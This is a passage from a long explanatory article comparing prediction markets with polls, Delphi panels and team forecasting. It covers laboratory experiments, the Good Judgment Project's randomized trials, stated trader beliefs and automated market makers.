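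None of the mechanisms did well in absolute terms. In the simple setting, a group that ignored every flip and always forecast 30 percent would never have been off by more than 10 percentage points, which is a distance of at most 0.14. The best mechanism's average distance was nearly twice that. The poll's forecast fell outside the sensible range of 20 to 40 percent in 11 of 32 rounds, more often than any other mechanism's. In the complex setting, even the poll usually did worse than someone with no evidence would have.

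### Why the double auction failed

Healy and colleagues think the eight contracts divided the traders' attention too much. The three students made 5 trades a minute with two outcomes but only 2.6 with eight, and 46 percent of the trades with eight outcomes were in the two most active contracts. The probabilities of three tails (32 percent) and three heads (about 5 percent) are the same whichever order the coins are in. Anyone who worked this out could have profited whenever the price was wrong, but the double auction's prices for these two contracts were less accurate than any other mechanism's forecasts.

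Incentives probably mattered too. Healy and colleagues counted the students who first moved the forecast away from the right answer and later moved it back, as Alice did in Roughgarden's example. They found 14 in the double auction and 12 in pari-mutuel betting, compared with 5 under the market scoring rule and 3 in the poll. Some of these may have been honest mistakes, since a confused student who later worked out the answer would have made the same moves.

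The poll and the market scoring rule also paid people to take part, an average of 26 cents per student per round in the simple setting and 35 cents in the complex one. Without a subsidy, it can be rational to stay out, and in 9 of the 32 complex rounds nobody bought a pari-mutuel ticket.

Finally, averaging limits how much one person can harm the group's forecast, whereas under the market scoring rule the last person to move sets it. In the simple setting, the poll collected 28 final reports that were worse than average, but its combined forecast was worse than average only 8 times.

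The poll had the advantages of a subsidy, shared payments and averaging, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The market scoring rule had only the subsidy, and with eight outcomes it did significantly better than the double auction (p = 0.002), which suggests that always being able to trade helps. In a much larger trial on 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues also found an automated market maker more accurate than a double auction.

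### Meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and a market

The iterated poll is a simplified version of the Delphi method, which grew out of work at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force. According to Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), business and government have used Delphi since the 1950s, and it is relatively simple and cheap to run. Delphi participants give estimates and comments anonymously, see a summary of everyone's responses, and then answer again. Unlike the students in the coin experiment, they can explain their reasoning.

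In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) tested Delphi against the other three methods. They randomly assigned 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Nearly all the groups had four to six members.

- In a face-to-face meeting, the students sat around a table and agreed on an answer.
- In a nominal group, they wrote down estimates alone, discussed them, and then wrote final estimates alone. The median was the group's answer.
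- In the Delphi groups, they worked at separate computers for two rounds. Between rounds they saw everyone's estimates, confidence ranges and comments, and the median of the second round was the group's answer.
- In the prediction market, they traded with an automated market maker using $30,000 each in play money, and the last price was the group's answer.

The students estimated ten percentages from an almanac. One question gave the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 1900, 4.1 percent, and asked for the share in 2000. The 1900 figure was also the market's opening price. Each contract paid the correct percentage in dollars, so a price of $15 was an estimate of 15 percent, not a probability.

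Delphi had the lowest mean absolute error, at 5.62 percentage points, followed by nominal groups at 5.92, markets at 7.07 and meetings at 7.21. Overall, the differences among the four were not statistically significant. Of the ten individual questions, Delphi was significantly better than meetings on two and markets were significantly worse than meetings on three, and neither had a significant result in the opposite direction. Thirty such comparisons would produce one or two significant results by chance, so the results on individual questions are weak evidence.

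A more useful comparison is with the estimates students made before they interacted, which Graefe and Armstrong had for the nominal and Delphi groups and six of the market groups. All three methods were more accurate than the typical individual, but only Delphi was significantly more accurate than the mean of the group's initial estimates. The market was less accurate than that mean on six of the ten questions, though not significantly, so averaging the first answers would have worked about as well as trading. Part of Delphi's gain may have arisen because the researchers took the median of its final answers but the mean of the initial ones, and a median is less sensitive to one extreme guess.

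The result surprised the eight experts, including Robin Hanson, whom Graefe and Armstrong had asked to predict the ranking. As a group, the experts ranked Delphi first, markets second and nominal groups third, and none expected meetings to beat any of the structured methods.

### What the participants thought

The students rated their method on eight attributes after the session. Prediction markets came last on six and second to last on the other two, and traders found taking part much harder than members of any other group did. Nominal groups had the best ratings on seven of the eight. People liked meetings but had the least confidence in the answers. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their answers.

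Graefe and Armstrong suspect that traders disliked being unable to explain themselves. A trader who buys at $12 shows the others that the price looks low, but not why. The prizes may have added to the dislike, because traders competed for individual prizes within their own market, while members of the other groups shared prizes for their group's accuracy.

Ratings matter to an organisation that needs its staff to take part and its managers to accept the answer. Outsiders misread prices too. When a contract on the American bank bailout traded at $80 in 2008, a CNNMoney writer reported that 80 percent of participants expected it to pass, although the price implied an 80 percent chance of passage.

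### Letting traders talk

Some evidence suggests that small markets do better when traders can talk. In *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems* (2007), Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran compared 12 trading groups with 12 discussion groups of four students each. The groups estimated how college students would divide their purchases among five unreleased mobile phones. The traders took turns at a computer that always quoted a price, and they could talk to each other.

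Both methods ranked the phones correctly when estimates were averaged over their 12 groups. The trading groups' estimates varied much less from one group to the next, which matters because a company will normally run only one market or meeting.

The benchmark is weak, however. The phones weren't yet on sale, so the researchers polled 134 people on which one they would choose, with margins of error of 6 to 8 points. Every contract also opened at $20, each trade moved the price by $1, and the benchmark shares ranged from 13 to 29 percent, so part of the markets' consistency could come from their common starting point.

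Reig and Schoder's *Forecasting Accuracy* found that prediction markets had no such advantage over a simple survey that asked for a forecast of the same quantity. Both methods were highly accurate with only 6 to 17 participants, and the survey was slightly better and cheaper.

### From small groups to crowds

These experiments differed most in how information was spread among participants. In the coin experiment, each student held evidence that nobody else had. Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, which left a market little information to combine. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, Graefe's dissertation, reports that markets seemed particularly valuable when several group members had valid information. It also describes a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which markets and Delphi did equally well.

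The double auction failed in the coin experiment even though the information was as scattered as possible, but the students had to do difficult probability calculations to interpret that information correctly before they could trade on it. An election trader with private polling has an easier job, because she only has to decide whether the price is too low.

Small groups weaken both markets and polls. In a market of three, a trader may find no willing counterparty. An average of three forecasts misses most of the benefit of a crowd. In the football contest, that benefit kept growing up to about 200 players. The laboratory polls also did not use a tuned aggregate.

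The sessions were also short. Graefe and Armstrong's lasted an hour, and no news arrived while the students were working. The researchers supplied the facts or relied on what students already knew, so nobody gained by searching for information, one of the main activities a market is supposed to reward.

Answering almanac questions and estimating market shares are even further from forecasting events. An error of 6 percentage points can be good or bad depending on the question, and it does not measure calibration. Graefe and Armstrong themselves cite evidence from 1986 that findings about calibration on general-knowledge questions do not carry over to forecasting, because the two involve different levels of uncertainty.

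## The Good Judgment Project: a randomized test on 261 world events

The first large experiment on both systems used real events and gave participants months rather than an hour to think about them. It began with a 2010 call from IARPA, which wanted researchers to improve "judgment-based forecasts" by mathematically combining many independent judgments, according to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015). The agency funded five competing teams. One, described in UC Irvine's *Crowd mentality* (2011), included scientists from seven universities and a private company, who had to meet yearly goals to keep their funding. Another was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore.

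### Four seasons of questions

The tournament ran for four seasons of about nine months each. IARPA required each team to collect forecasts online and combine them into a single prediction per question per day, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The questions included whether a world leader would stay in power, who would win the German parliamentary elections, and which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola by a certain date. The median question stayed open for 82 days, and a quarter for more than 153.

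Daily scoring rewarded teams that were both early and right. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes the contest as a race to push probabilities towards zero for events that did not happen and towards 100 percent for events that did, while avoiding the steep penalty for being confidently wrong. The Good Judgment Project won. Its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent on 86.2 percent of all daily forecasts. They beat the other teams by 40 percent. They also beat the simple average of a control group by 60 percent; members of that group worked alone and without training.

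These margins are between the Project's best formula and its rivals, so they do not show whether polls or markets are more accurate. They also partly reflect the Project's size. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers said that the Project had recruited more people than the other teams, with 3,000 to 4,000 volunteers in each of the first two seasons.

### Recruits, payments and play money

The Project recruited volunteers through email lists, professional societies, research institutes, alumni associations and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and first had to complete about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests and an hour of online training. More than 80 percent were men, and their average age was 36.

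Atanasov and colleagues report that anyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a gift certificate, worth $150 in the first season and $250 in later ones, and that returning forecasters got another $100. Payment did not depend on accuracy, but good forecasters could win recognition. Leaderboards showed the top 50 people in each condition, ranked by Brier score in the polls and by total balance in the markets. The top 2 percent of each condition could become elite forecasters the following season and were then invited to a workshop with travel paid.

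Poll forecasters had no play money to ration, but like traders, they could benefit from being selective about which questions they took on. If a forecaster skipped a question, the Project filled in the average score of the active forecasters in the same condition, so anyone who expected to do worse than average was better off skipping it.

The two leaderboards encouraged different attitudes to risk, though. On the Project's 0-to-2 scale, a poll forecaster could lose at most 2 points on any one question before averaging. In the market, one large bet could account for much of a trader's gain or loss over a season. A mid-table trader who wanted to reach the top 50 had reason to gamble, because they could lose only play money.

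### The first season: markets beat teams until the formula came in

Ungar and colleagues reported on the first season, in which more than 2,000 people took part. The Project randomly assigned each person to one of 12 groups, which combined three training conditions (none, probability or scenario analysis) with four ways of working. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of others' forecasts, and some traded in a prediction market. The rest worked in online teams of 15 to 20 whose members had to justify their forecasts to one another.

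With simple averaging, the teams made much smaller errors than people working alone, but the market's errors were smaller still. After the researchers applied their formula to the teams' forecasts, the teams were more accurate than the market. Seeing other people's forecasts helped about as much as trading did, which suggests that much of a market's advantage over people forecasting alone may come from showing everyone a price.

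The formula was an early version of the tuned aggregate. Instead of a cut-off for old forecasts, it used exponential decay, with a time constant of a couple of days. If the constant is two days, a four-day-old forecast counts about a seventh as much as a new one. The formula also weighted forecasters by their results on tests of intelligence, personality and political knowledge, which helped least. Extremizing helped most. Ungar and colleagues used values of a between 3 and 4, and with a = 3 the formula turns 70 percent into 93 percent.

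They explain this large correction by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Some of the uncertainty about a future exchange rate is irreducible, and an expert predicts the rate little better than a regular reader of the Wall Street Journal. With a rigged election in an obscure country, somebody knows the answer but most people do not. Suppose half the crowd knows enough to say 90 percent and the other half knows nothing and says 50. The average is 70 percent, and it takes a = 2.6 to bring it back to 90. The same correction would make the exchange rate forecast overconfident.

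By the fourth season, the Project had settled on a = 1.5 for its ordinary team polls, which raises a 70 percent forecast only to 78 percent. Its recency filter and steep performance weights had probably already removed many of the uninformed answers near 50 percent.

Ungar and colleagues conclude that working in groups was "the clear winner, beating the prediction markets." Their chart supports a narrower claim, that the teams beat the market only after the formula was applied. They report no statistical test of this lead and do not describe testing the formula on questions other than those used to choose its settings. But they say the results were not very sensitive to the exact settings, which makes it less likely that the whole lead came from fitting the formula to known outcomes.

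### What kind of market ran in the first season?

Ungar and colleagues do not say whether their traders used a double auction or an automated market maker. Atanasov and colleagues list double auctions in seasons 2 and 3 and LMSR markets in seasons 3 and 4, but no market in season 1. They also describe seasons 2 to 4 as the three seasons in which markets and polls ran in parallel, which seems to conflict with the earlier paper.

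The Project planned a market from the beginning. Its 2011 recruitment call, quoted in a LessWrong post titled *Get paid to train your rationality*, lists a prediction market among the tools the Project would compare. The call sent volunteers to a registration page hosted by Crowdcast, a forecasting software company, and the Project's blog named Leslie Fine of Crowdcast as one of the Project's researchers. Crowdcast may therefore have supplied the first market, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

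The first season is best read as a comparison with a play-money market of unknown design, so it can't count as a third season of evidence about double auctions.

### The randomized trial

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers the second and third seasons, which had 114 and 147 resolved questions, 261 in all. The Project randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to a double auction, to an independent poll in which people forecast alone, or to a team poll with up to 15 members per team. According to Scientific American, the researchers collected about half a million predictions.

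Random assignment removes a weakness of the football comparisons. People who opened a TradeSports account may have known or cared more about football than people who entered a free contest, and nobody could separate that difference from the effect of trading. In the Good Judgment Project, participants in all three conditions came from the same recruiting drive and were assigned at random.

At the end of each season, the Project also moved its elite forecasters into a separate condition and recruited newcomers, so the trial compares crowds of ordinary volunteers, some of them with a season's experience. It drew the elite forecasters fairly evenly from the conditions being compared. The newly promoted forecasters who joined elite teams after the second season included 26 from team polls, 25 from independent polls and 21 from markets.

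In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. The tuned team polls were more accurate than the market prices. The ranking was the same in the first season, although the designs differed.

| | Season 1 (Ungar and colleagues) | Seasons 2 and 3 (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of market | Not stated | Double auction, play money |
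| Most accurate | Tuned team polls | Tuned team polls |
| Second | Market price | Market price |
| Third | Simple average of team forecasts | Simple average of poll forecasts |

The polls' lead was moderate. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, wrote in Scientific American that polls cut errors by 10 to 20 percent relative to markets. Someone who always gives 68 percent to the outcome that happens scores 0.20 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale. If a market averaged 0.20, cutting that score by 10 to 20 percent would be equivalent to always giving 70 to 72 percent. A policymaker would hardly notice the difference on one question, but it adds up over hundreds of questions.

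The result depended on the formula, because the polls did worse than the market without it. An organisation that copied only the polling website and averaged the answers would probably do worse than a market of this kind. Official summaries tend to simplify the finding. *ACE Forecasting*, a page on a US government website, reports that, given the advanced algorithms, "opinion surveys" surpassed prediction markets as the best way to elicit probabilities. These surveys were prediction polls, and the trial compared them with only one type of market. Tetlock made a more modest claim in Penn Today, that one can "get just as much" out of a tournament that uses prediction surveys.

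### The lead was largest early in long questions

The polls had their biggest advantage at the start of long-running questions. Atanasov and colleagues report that the double auction did worse than team polls when the answer was months away, but that the two were about equally accurate in the last few weeks. *Research summary: prediction polling*, a blogger's literature review, says the polls' advantage was particularly large at both the beginning and the end of a question's life, but the researchers' own later account contradicts the claim about the end.

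Because the Project averaged scores over every day, better early forecasts could determine which method scored better on a question. For example, a question might be open for 120 days and resolve yes. If the market is at 50 percent for the first 60 days while the poll is at 70, and both are at 90 for the last 60, the market scores 0.50 on each early day and 0.02 on each late one, an average of 0.26. The poll averages 0.10, although someone who consulted the two only in the last 60 days would have found no difference between them.

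Low liquidity is one likely reason for the market's slow start. *Research summary: prediction polling* reports that the researchers also suspected it, speculating that forecasters were most uncertain in these periods, which led to wide gaps between bids and asks. Suppose a new contract last traded at $45, the best bid is $40 and the best ask is $70. A trader who thinks the event has a 60 percent chance won't pay $70. She can bid $55, but the last price stays at $45 until somebody sells to her. In a poll, her 60 percent estimate would enter the average immediately.

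Money tied up in long questions probably made the problem worse. If an event six months away trades at $90 and a trader is 97 percent sure it will happen, buying the contract earns her $7 on average, or about 8 percent in half a year. If another contract trades at $60, pays out in two weeks and is worth $70 by her estimate, she can expect to earn 17 percent in those two weeks. With only $10,000 to spend on more than a hundred questions, she will sensibly buy the short contract and leave the long one mispriced. A poll forecaster can answer both questions without giving up anything on the others.

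### Only the polls had teams

Traders worked alone, while the winning poll forecasts came from people who could discuss the questions. The trial therefore compares solitary trading with a combination of polling, teamwork and a formula, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

*Research summary: prediction polling* gives rough effect sizes from the tournament's early results. Teamwork and probability training each improved accuracy by about 10 percent, and the combining formula improved it by 35 percent over an unweighted average. These effects were largely independent. If the gain from teamwork carried over in full to the combined forecast, it could account for at least half of a lead of 10 to 20 percent over the market.

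It would be fairer to compare traders working alone with polled forecasters working alone, but the published claim that polls beat markets covers only team polls. In the same tournament, the Project also asked some traders to state a probability each time they placed an order, so the two methods can be compared using the same people.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* recommends polls that have scoring feedback, collaboration features and statistical aggregation; the researchers did not claim that polling alone beats trading. The comparison is arguably fair to each system as organisations would use it, since traders gain little by giving good advice to the people they trade against. But Ungar and colleagues note that many corporate markets let traders add comments, and the traders in the phone experiment could talk to one another. The Project did not test a market whose traders could work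 in teams.

### Only the polls had a formula

The poll forecasts also benefited from statistical corrections, and the researchers worked more on improving the formula than on designing the market. Atanasov answers in Penn Today that a market "has its own way of identifying skill," through traders' earnings.

The answer is reasonable, but a market is slow to give better forecasters more influence. Novices and experts started with the same balance, and so with equal influence. Traders could profit before a question closed by selling at a better price, but many gains came only when the question resolved. Half the questions were open for 82 days or more, in a season of about nine months. A trader would need about 16 times the median trader's balance to match the weight that the fourth season's formula gave the best forecaster in the ordinary teams.

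A formula also needs time. Atanasov writes that the researchers needed a track record of about twenty questions before they could give the better forecasters more weight. After that, they could reweight a forecaster's predictions on every open question at once, whereas a successful trader has to place bets in each market.

### Play money and few traders

Traders might have worked harder with real money at stake. Atanasov and colleagues cite the 2004 football study as evidence that markets can work without real money, but that study included a caveat about less popular subjects. The caveat applies here, since few people follow politics in Zimbabwe as closely as fans follow football.

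Atanasov wrote in Scientific American that nobody knew whether a market would perform better with strong real-money incentives and thousands of traders instead of hundreds.

The poll forecasters had no financial reason to be accurate either. Real money would change the ranking only if it improved the market by more than cash prizes for accuracy would improve the poll. Crowd size matters more for the market than for the poll, because an extra trader makes it easier for everyone else to trade, while a poll that already has hundreds of forecasters gains much less from another one.

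Of the objections, the Project collected the best evidence for the one about liquidity. In the third season, it ran an automated market maker alongside the double auction, and the market maker was more accurate. At least some of the polls' lead in the 261-question trial therefore came from comparing them with a double auction, the market design that depends most on having plenty of people ready to trade.

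## The same traders asked for a price and a probability

The trial on 261 world events compared traders with other people, many of whom could consult teammates and none of whom saw a market price. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) removed those differences in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* by taking both kinds of forecast from the same traders. In the tournament's third season, anyone placing an order in the Good Judgment Project's double auction first had to state how likely they thought the event was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each order therefore came with both a price and a probability.

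The Project randomly assigned 750 people to this market over the season, according to Atanasov and colleagues, and 535 of them placed at least one order. Those 535 supplied both the prices and the beliefs, so neither method could do better by having cleverer or keener participants. They also had the same information for both answers, because they could see the last price and the leading bids and asks when they stated a belief. The methods still differed in the form of the answers and in how those answers were combined.

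Dana and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. They left out questions with more than two possible answers because traders had given a probability only for the answer they were betting on. The questions ranged from whether Angela Merkel would win the German election to whether construction would begin on an oil pipeline from Lamu, in Kenya. The traders placed 46,168 orders, about 37,000 of which resulted in trades.

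### Did the traders take the question seriously?

The traders' gift cards and leaderboard ranks did not depend on how accurate their stated probabilities were, so a trader in a hurry could have typed any number. Dana and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few.

Traders' stated beliefs and order prices had a correlation of 0.66. Only 16 percent of orders had an expected loss by the trader's own estimate, such as paying $65 for a contract on an event the trader gave a 45 percent chance. These orders were more common when traders were closing a position (28 percent) than opening one (13 percent), which suggests that some traders accepted a poor price to secure a profit. Traders who stated more accurate beliefs tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55.

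### From 0.283 to 0.210

Dana and colleagues combined the beliefs using a formula tuned on other forecasters from an earlier season, so they did not fit it to the test questions. The table shows the score after each step.

| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Stated beliefs, simple average | 0.283 |
| Stated beliefs, newest 20 percent only | 0.249 |
| The same, with performance weighting | 0.217 |
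| The same, with extremizing (full formula) | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the full-formula beliefs | 0.210 |

The recency filter mattered a great deal, probably because of how the Project collected beliefs. A trader who buys a contract in October and holds it until March has no reason to place another order, so the October belief stays in the simple average for five months. The formula also gave each trader a weight from 0.1 to 1 for past accuracy and raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted 10,000 times as much as the worst and about 11 times as much as someone whose weight was halfway between theirs. Extremizing, with a = 2, supplied only about a tenth of the total improvement, although it had been the most useful step in the different formula used in the Project's first season.

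As in the larger trial, the simple average of the beliefs was clearly less accurate than the price, while the beliefs combined with the full formula were slightly more accurate. The difference of 0.017 in Brier score is equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6 percent instead of 66.3 percent, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Dana and colleagues describe it as a 12 percent reduction, but it is 7.5 percent based on the scores they report.

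They also found that the beliefs had a significantly lower mean absolute error than the prices (p < 0.001). This measure averages the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it. The result is weak evidence that the beliefs were better, because the measure rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects an error of 0.42 if they forecast 70 percent, but only 0.30 if they forecast 100 percent. A formula that pushes forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent therefore has an advantage on this measure even if it is no better informed.

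### Why averaging the two helped

The average of the price and the combined beliefs also scored 0.210, but its lead over the price alone was significant (p = 0.004), and it did better than the price on 85 percent of the questions. The same lead was significant here because the price makes up half of the average, so the two forecasts can't differ much. The lead therefore varied much less from question to question than that of the combined beliefs alone, and its standard error was about half as large.

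Averaging two forecasts always gives a Brier score at least as good as the average of their separate scores, and the gain grows as the forecasts move further apart. Suppose the price is 60 percent, the combined belief is 80 percent and the event happens. The two forecasts score 0.32 and 0.08, which average 0.20, while a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.18.

Averaging the traders' reported beliefs with the market price does not guarantee a better forecast than the price alone. If the traders had only repeated the price with random errors, including their answers would have added noise and made the forecast worse. The combination did better, so the beliefs must have contained useful information that the last price did not. That information was more than added confidence, because extremizing the prices directly did not improve them.

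It is less clear what the stated probabilities added. Dana and colleagues interpret it as information that the market failed to collect, and a double auction can easily lose such information. If a buyer who believes the probability is 90 percent trades at $60 with a seller who believes it is 55 percent, the recorded price is $60. The buyer could show the strength of her belief by buying more, but only as far as her balance allows, whereas the formula uses her full 90 percent estimate.

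The price may also have been a noisy measure of what the traders knew, because it came from a single trade, whereas the combined belief averages many recent answers. Dana and colleagues compare the two measures to asking one person the same question twice, which improves accuracy even though the person has learned nothing in between. They do not report how an average of recent trade prices, filtered and weighted like the beliefs, would have scored, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from asking for probabilities and how much from averaging and from knowing who had been right before.

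The 113 questions also provide less evidence than 113 unrelated ones would. At least seven concerned the crisis in Ukraine in early 2014, and two, with different deadlines, were about whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef. One surprise could affect the scores on several questions, so the p-value of 0.004 is probably somewhat too low.

### A corrected chart and overpriced long shots

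In May 2019, two months after *Are markets more accurate than polls?* was published, Dana and colleagues replaced its chart comparing the combined beliefs with the market price at each price level. A 2023 corrigendum documents the change. The original chart plotted both the "yes" and the "no" side of every question, so its upper half was a mirror image of its lower half. It seemed to show beliefs that were more extreme than prices in both directions, a pattern the article's text still describes. The corrected chart uses one side of each question and shows that prices were mostly higher than the corresponding beliefs. The correction changed no scores.

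The new pattern suggests a more specific fault in the market, which is that it priced unusual events too high. Many of the questions asked whether such an event would happen by a deadline, such as Iran abolishing its presidency or Brazil or India becoming a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Most such events don't happen. Events priced between 41 and 50 percent during the first half of a question's life happened only about a quarter of the time. Over the same period, half of the combined beliefs were at 10 percent or lower, compared with 34 percent of the prices.

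Traders had little reason to correct these prices, because betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small profit. They could tell the Project that the chance was 3 percent without tying up any money. Bets on "yes" also pay out as soon as the event happens, while bets on "no" pay out only at the deadline. Dana and colleagues think this difference in timing inflated prices and beliefs about equally, but their corrected chart suggests that it inflated prices more.

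Some of the gain from combining may therefore have come from lowering the prices of unlikely events by a few points. This would fit with the combination beating the price on as many as 85 percent of the questions.

### Distant questions and wide spreads

The beliefs owed their whole lead to the first half of each question's life.

| Forecast | Brier score, first half | Brier score, second half |
|---|---|---|
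| Market price | 0.271 | 0.185 |
| Combined beliefs | 0.232 | 0.191 |
| Average of the two | 0.240 | 0.181 |

In the second half, the combined beliefs were slightly overconfident. The formula used the same extremizing constant throughout, which was probably too strong once most traders had seen the same late news.

Dana and colleagues then used a regression to separate two possible reasons for the market's slow start: the time left until resolution and the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best ask. They had 11,251 observations, one for each question on each day. The result was

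price's Brier score − beliefs' Brier score = −0.042 + 0.197 × spread + 0.014 × months to resolution

where a spread of $20 on a $100 contract counts as 0.20, and a positive result means that the beliefs were more accurate. On the day before resolution, with a spread of $2, the formula gives about −0.04, so the price is ahead. Four months before resolution, with a best bid of $40 and a best ask of $60, it gives about +0.05 in favour of the beliefs. Even with no spread at all, the beliefs overtake the price when resolution is more than three months away.

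The effect of time is well established (p < 0.001), but the effect of the spread is much less certain than the article's table suggests. The table gives a standard error of 0.009 for the spread, whereas the test statistic in the text implies one of about 0.088. If the larger figure is correct, the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

An organiser who finds it burdensome to ask traders for probabilities could therefore ask only early on. Dana and colleagues simulated using beliefs for the first 30 days of each question and the price alone after that, which gave a score of 0.218. This achieved about half of the gain from combining beliefs with prices, while using beliefs on only 30 percent of the days. Using beliefs on a random half of the days gave 0.219. They chose the early period after seeing that beliefs did well there, so the benefit might be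 smaller on new questions.

### Locked-up funds and unmatched orders

Dana and colleagues tested two explanations for the market's poor early forecasts. One was that traders did not want to lock up money in distant questions, which they reasoned would leave prices miscalibrated, short of the probabilities traders believed. But traders' reported beliefs beat prices early on mostly because of better discrimination (0.283 against 0.249 for prices), and only a little because of better calibration (an error of 0.014 against 0.021). They concluded that locked-up funds were not the reason.

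The test is less decisive than that, because scarce funds can also damage discrimination. Suppose two events are both priced at $50, and a trader knows that one of them is nearly certain but has only $500 to spare. She buys ten contracts, which hardly moves the price, so the two events still trade at about the same level. Her stated belief of 95 percent, however, enters the formula in full.

The published components also add up to the Brier scores only if half of the outcomes happened, but far fewer than half of the events did. Dana and colleagues seem to have counted each question twice, once as "yes" and once as "no", as they had in the original chart. With this method, a forecaster who gives every question a 20 percent chance, when a fifth of the events happen, gets a discrimination score of 0.18 despite treating every question the same. The components are therefore a poor guide to whether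 the market lacked information or just overpriced unlikely events.

The other explanation was that informed traders could not find anyone to trade with. About a fifth of the orders never found a match, but each still came with a stated belief. Dana and colleagues found that adding the beliefs from unmatched orders to those from matched orders did not improve accuracy, either early or late. This test is more direct, and it rules out the simplest version of the liquidity problem. Thin trading could still have distorted the price itself, since a trade across a wide spread can move the last price a long way for no good reason.

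Concentrated trading may also have played a part. The ten most active traders placed a third of all orders and 44 percent of the contracts ordered, and the top 50 accounted for 70 percent of the contracts. The formula could favour accurate people even if they rarely traded.

### Beliefs stated in front of a price

The traders reported these beliefs after seeing the market price, which already scored 0.227, so the beliefs are not an independent prediction poll. If the traders started from that price and adjusted it, the accuracy of their answers depended partly on the market, and we can't tell from the 0.210 how well the same people would have done without one.

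*When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* (Mantovani and Filippin, 2026) reports laboratory evidence that market prices influence the beliefs traders state. In each round, 11 traders received private clues about whether most of the marbles in an urn were blue, and traded a contract that paid if they were. They stated their beliefs before and after trading, with a prize that rewarded accuracy. Their beliefs moved towards the market price, whether or not that was towards the truth. Traders whose clue ruled out a mostly blue urn gave it a 4 percent chance before a double auction and 13 percent afterwards. Disagreement among traders, measured by the variance of their beliefs, shrank by 21 to 25 percent, and the average trader knew less after trading than before.

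Seeing other people's forecasts can make each person more accurate but the group's average less accurate. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) ran an experiment on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. For randomly chosen stocks, randomly chosen users first made a forecast without seeing anyone else's, then could revise it after seeing the others. Users who saw the group's forecast had smaller errors on average, but they put less weight on what they alone knew, so early errors persisted and fewer errors cancelled out in the average. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for 10 of 13 stocks and less accurate for two. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in November 2015.

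Anchoring on the price therefore probably made the beliefs in the Project's market more accurate on their own than they would have been without a market, but also more like the price, so combining the two helped less. Beliefs collected before traders saw the price might have added more than 0.017. However, Da and Huang studied simple averages of earnings estimates, and a formula that weights the best forecasters 10,000 times as heavily as the worst might benefit less from independent answers.

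The stated beliefs were at a disadvantage because these traders, unlike the Project's poll forecasters, were not rewarded for accurate probabilities and so had no reason to refine them. They also stated a belief only when they placed an order. A trader who thought the price was exactly right had no reason to trade, so the formula left out that opinion, which a poll would have recorded. Having to name a probability may also have changed the trading, by making people notice when an order contradicted their own estimate. Dana and colleagues report no comparison with traders who were not asked for a probability.

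## Markets with an automated market maker, and crowds of top forecasters

Asking traders for probabilities was one way to get more out of a market with few traders, and changing the market's design was another. In its third season, the Good Judgment Project ran a market with an automated market maker alongside its double auction. In the fourth, it compared the automated market maker with team polls, and ran a second copy of each system for elite forecasters, the top 2 percent of participants from earlier seasons. Atanasov and colleagues, who report both experiments, found that the market was statistically tied with the polls, and that who did the forecasting mattered more than which system they used.

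### Two market designs on 147 questions

The Project randomly assigned 664 people to the double auction and 679 to the market maker, balancing newcomers and returning forecasters. Midway through the season it added more people, bringing each market to 750. Both markets had the same 147 questions. Earlier research on corporate markets had used different questions for each design, so nobody could tell whether a difference came from the market or from the questions.

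The market maker had an average Brier score of 0.211 on the 0-to-2 scale, 14 percent lower than the double auction's 0.245 (p = 0.024). The difference is equivalent to always assigning the correct answer a probability of 67.5 percent instead of 65 percent. Greater activity doesn't explain the market maker's advantage, since its median question had 74 traders and the double auction's had 80, and both averaged about 300 orders per question.

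Robin Hanson designed the LMSR for markets with few traders, so its advantage should be largest there. The evidence weakly supports this. The double auction did worst relative to the LMSR on questions with fewer than 100 traders, while the two markets scored about the same on busier questions. But the correlation between the number of traders and the score gap was only 0.17 (p = 0.035), so the number of traders accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in the gap. The published sign of that correlation also fits this pattern only if the scores are subtracted in the opposite order from the accompanying chart.

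The market maker's lead over the double auction was roughly constant across the number of days before resolution. But it shrank over the life of each question, from about 0.043 when the question opened to about 0.009 when it resolved. Both results can be true because a question 20 days from resolution may have just opened or may be nearly over. They suggest that the double auction struggled more with new markets than with distant events. A new double auction has no bids or asks until somebody posts them, whereas a market maker quotes a price from the start. If traders had mainly been avoiding distant questions because these tied up their money, the lead should have grown with the number of days left.

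The timing results, however, are less certain than their p-values suggest. Comparing one score per question implies a standard error of about 0.015 for the market maker's lead, while the day-by-day analysis gives 0.002. The day-by-day analysis treats each day as nearly independent evidence, although prices usually change little from one day to the next.

### Why the large exchanges use order books anyway

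The Project used play money, so its market maker's losses cost it nothing. With the same market maker setting, an organiser using real dollars could lose up to about $2.5 million on 147 yes/no questions.

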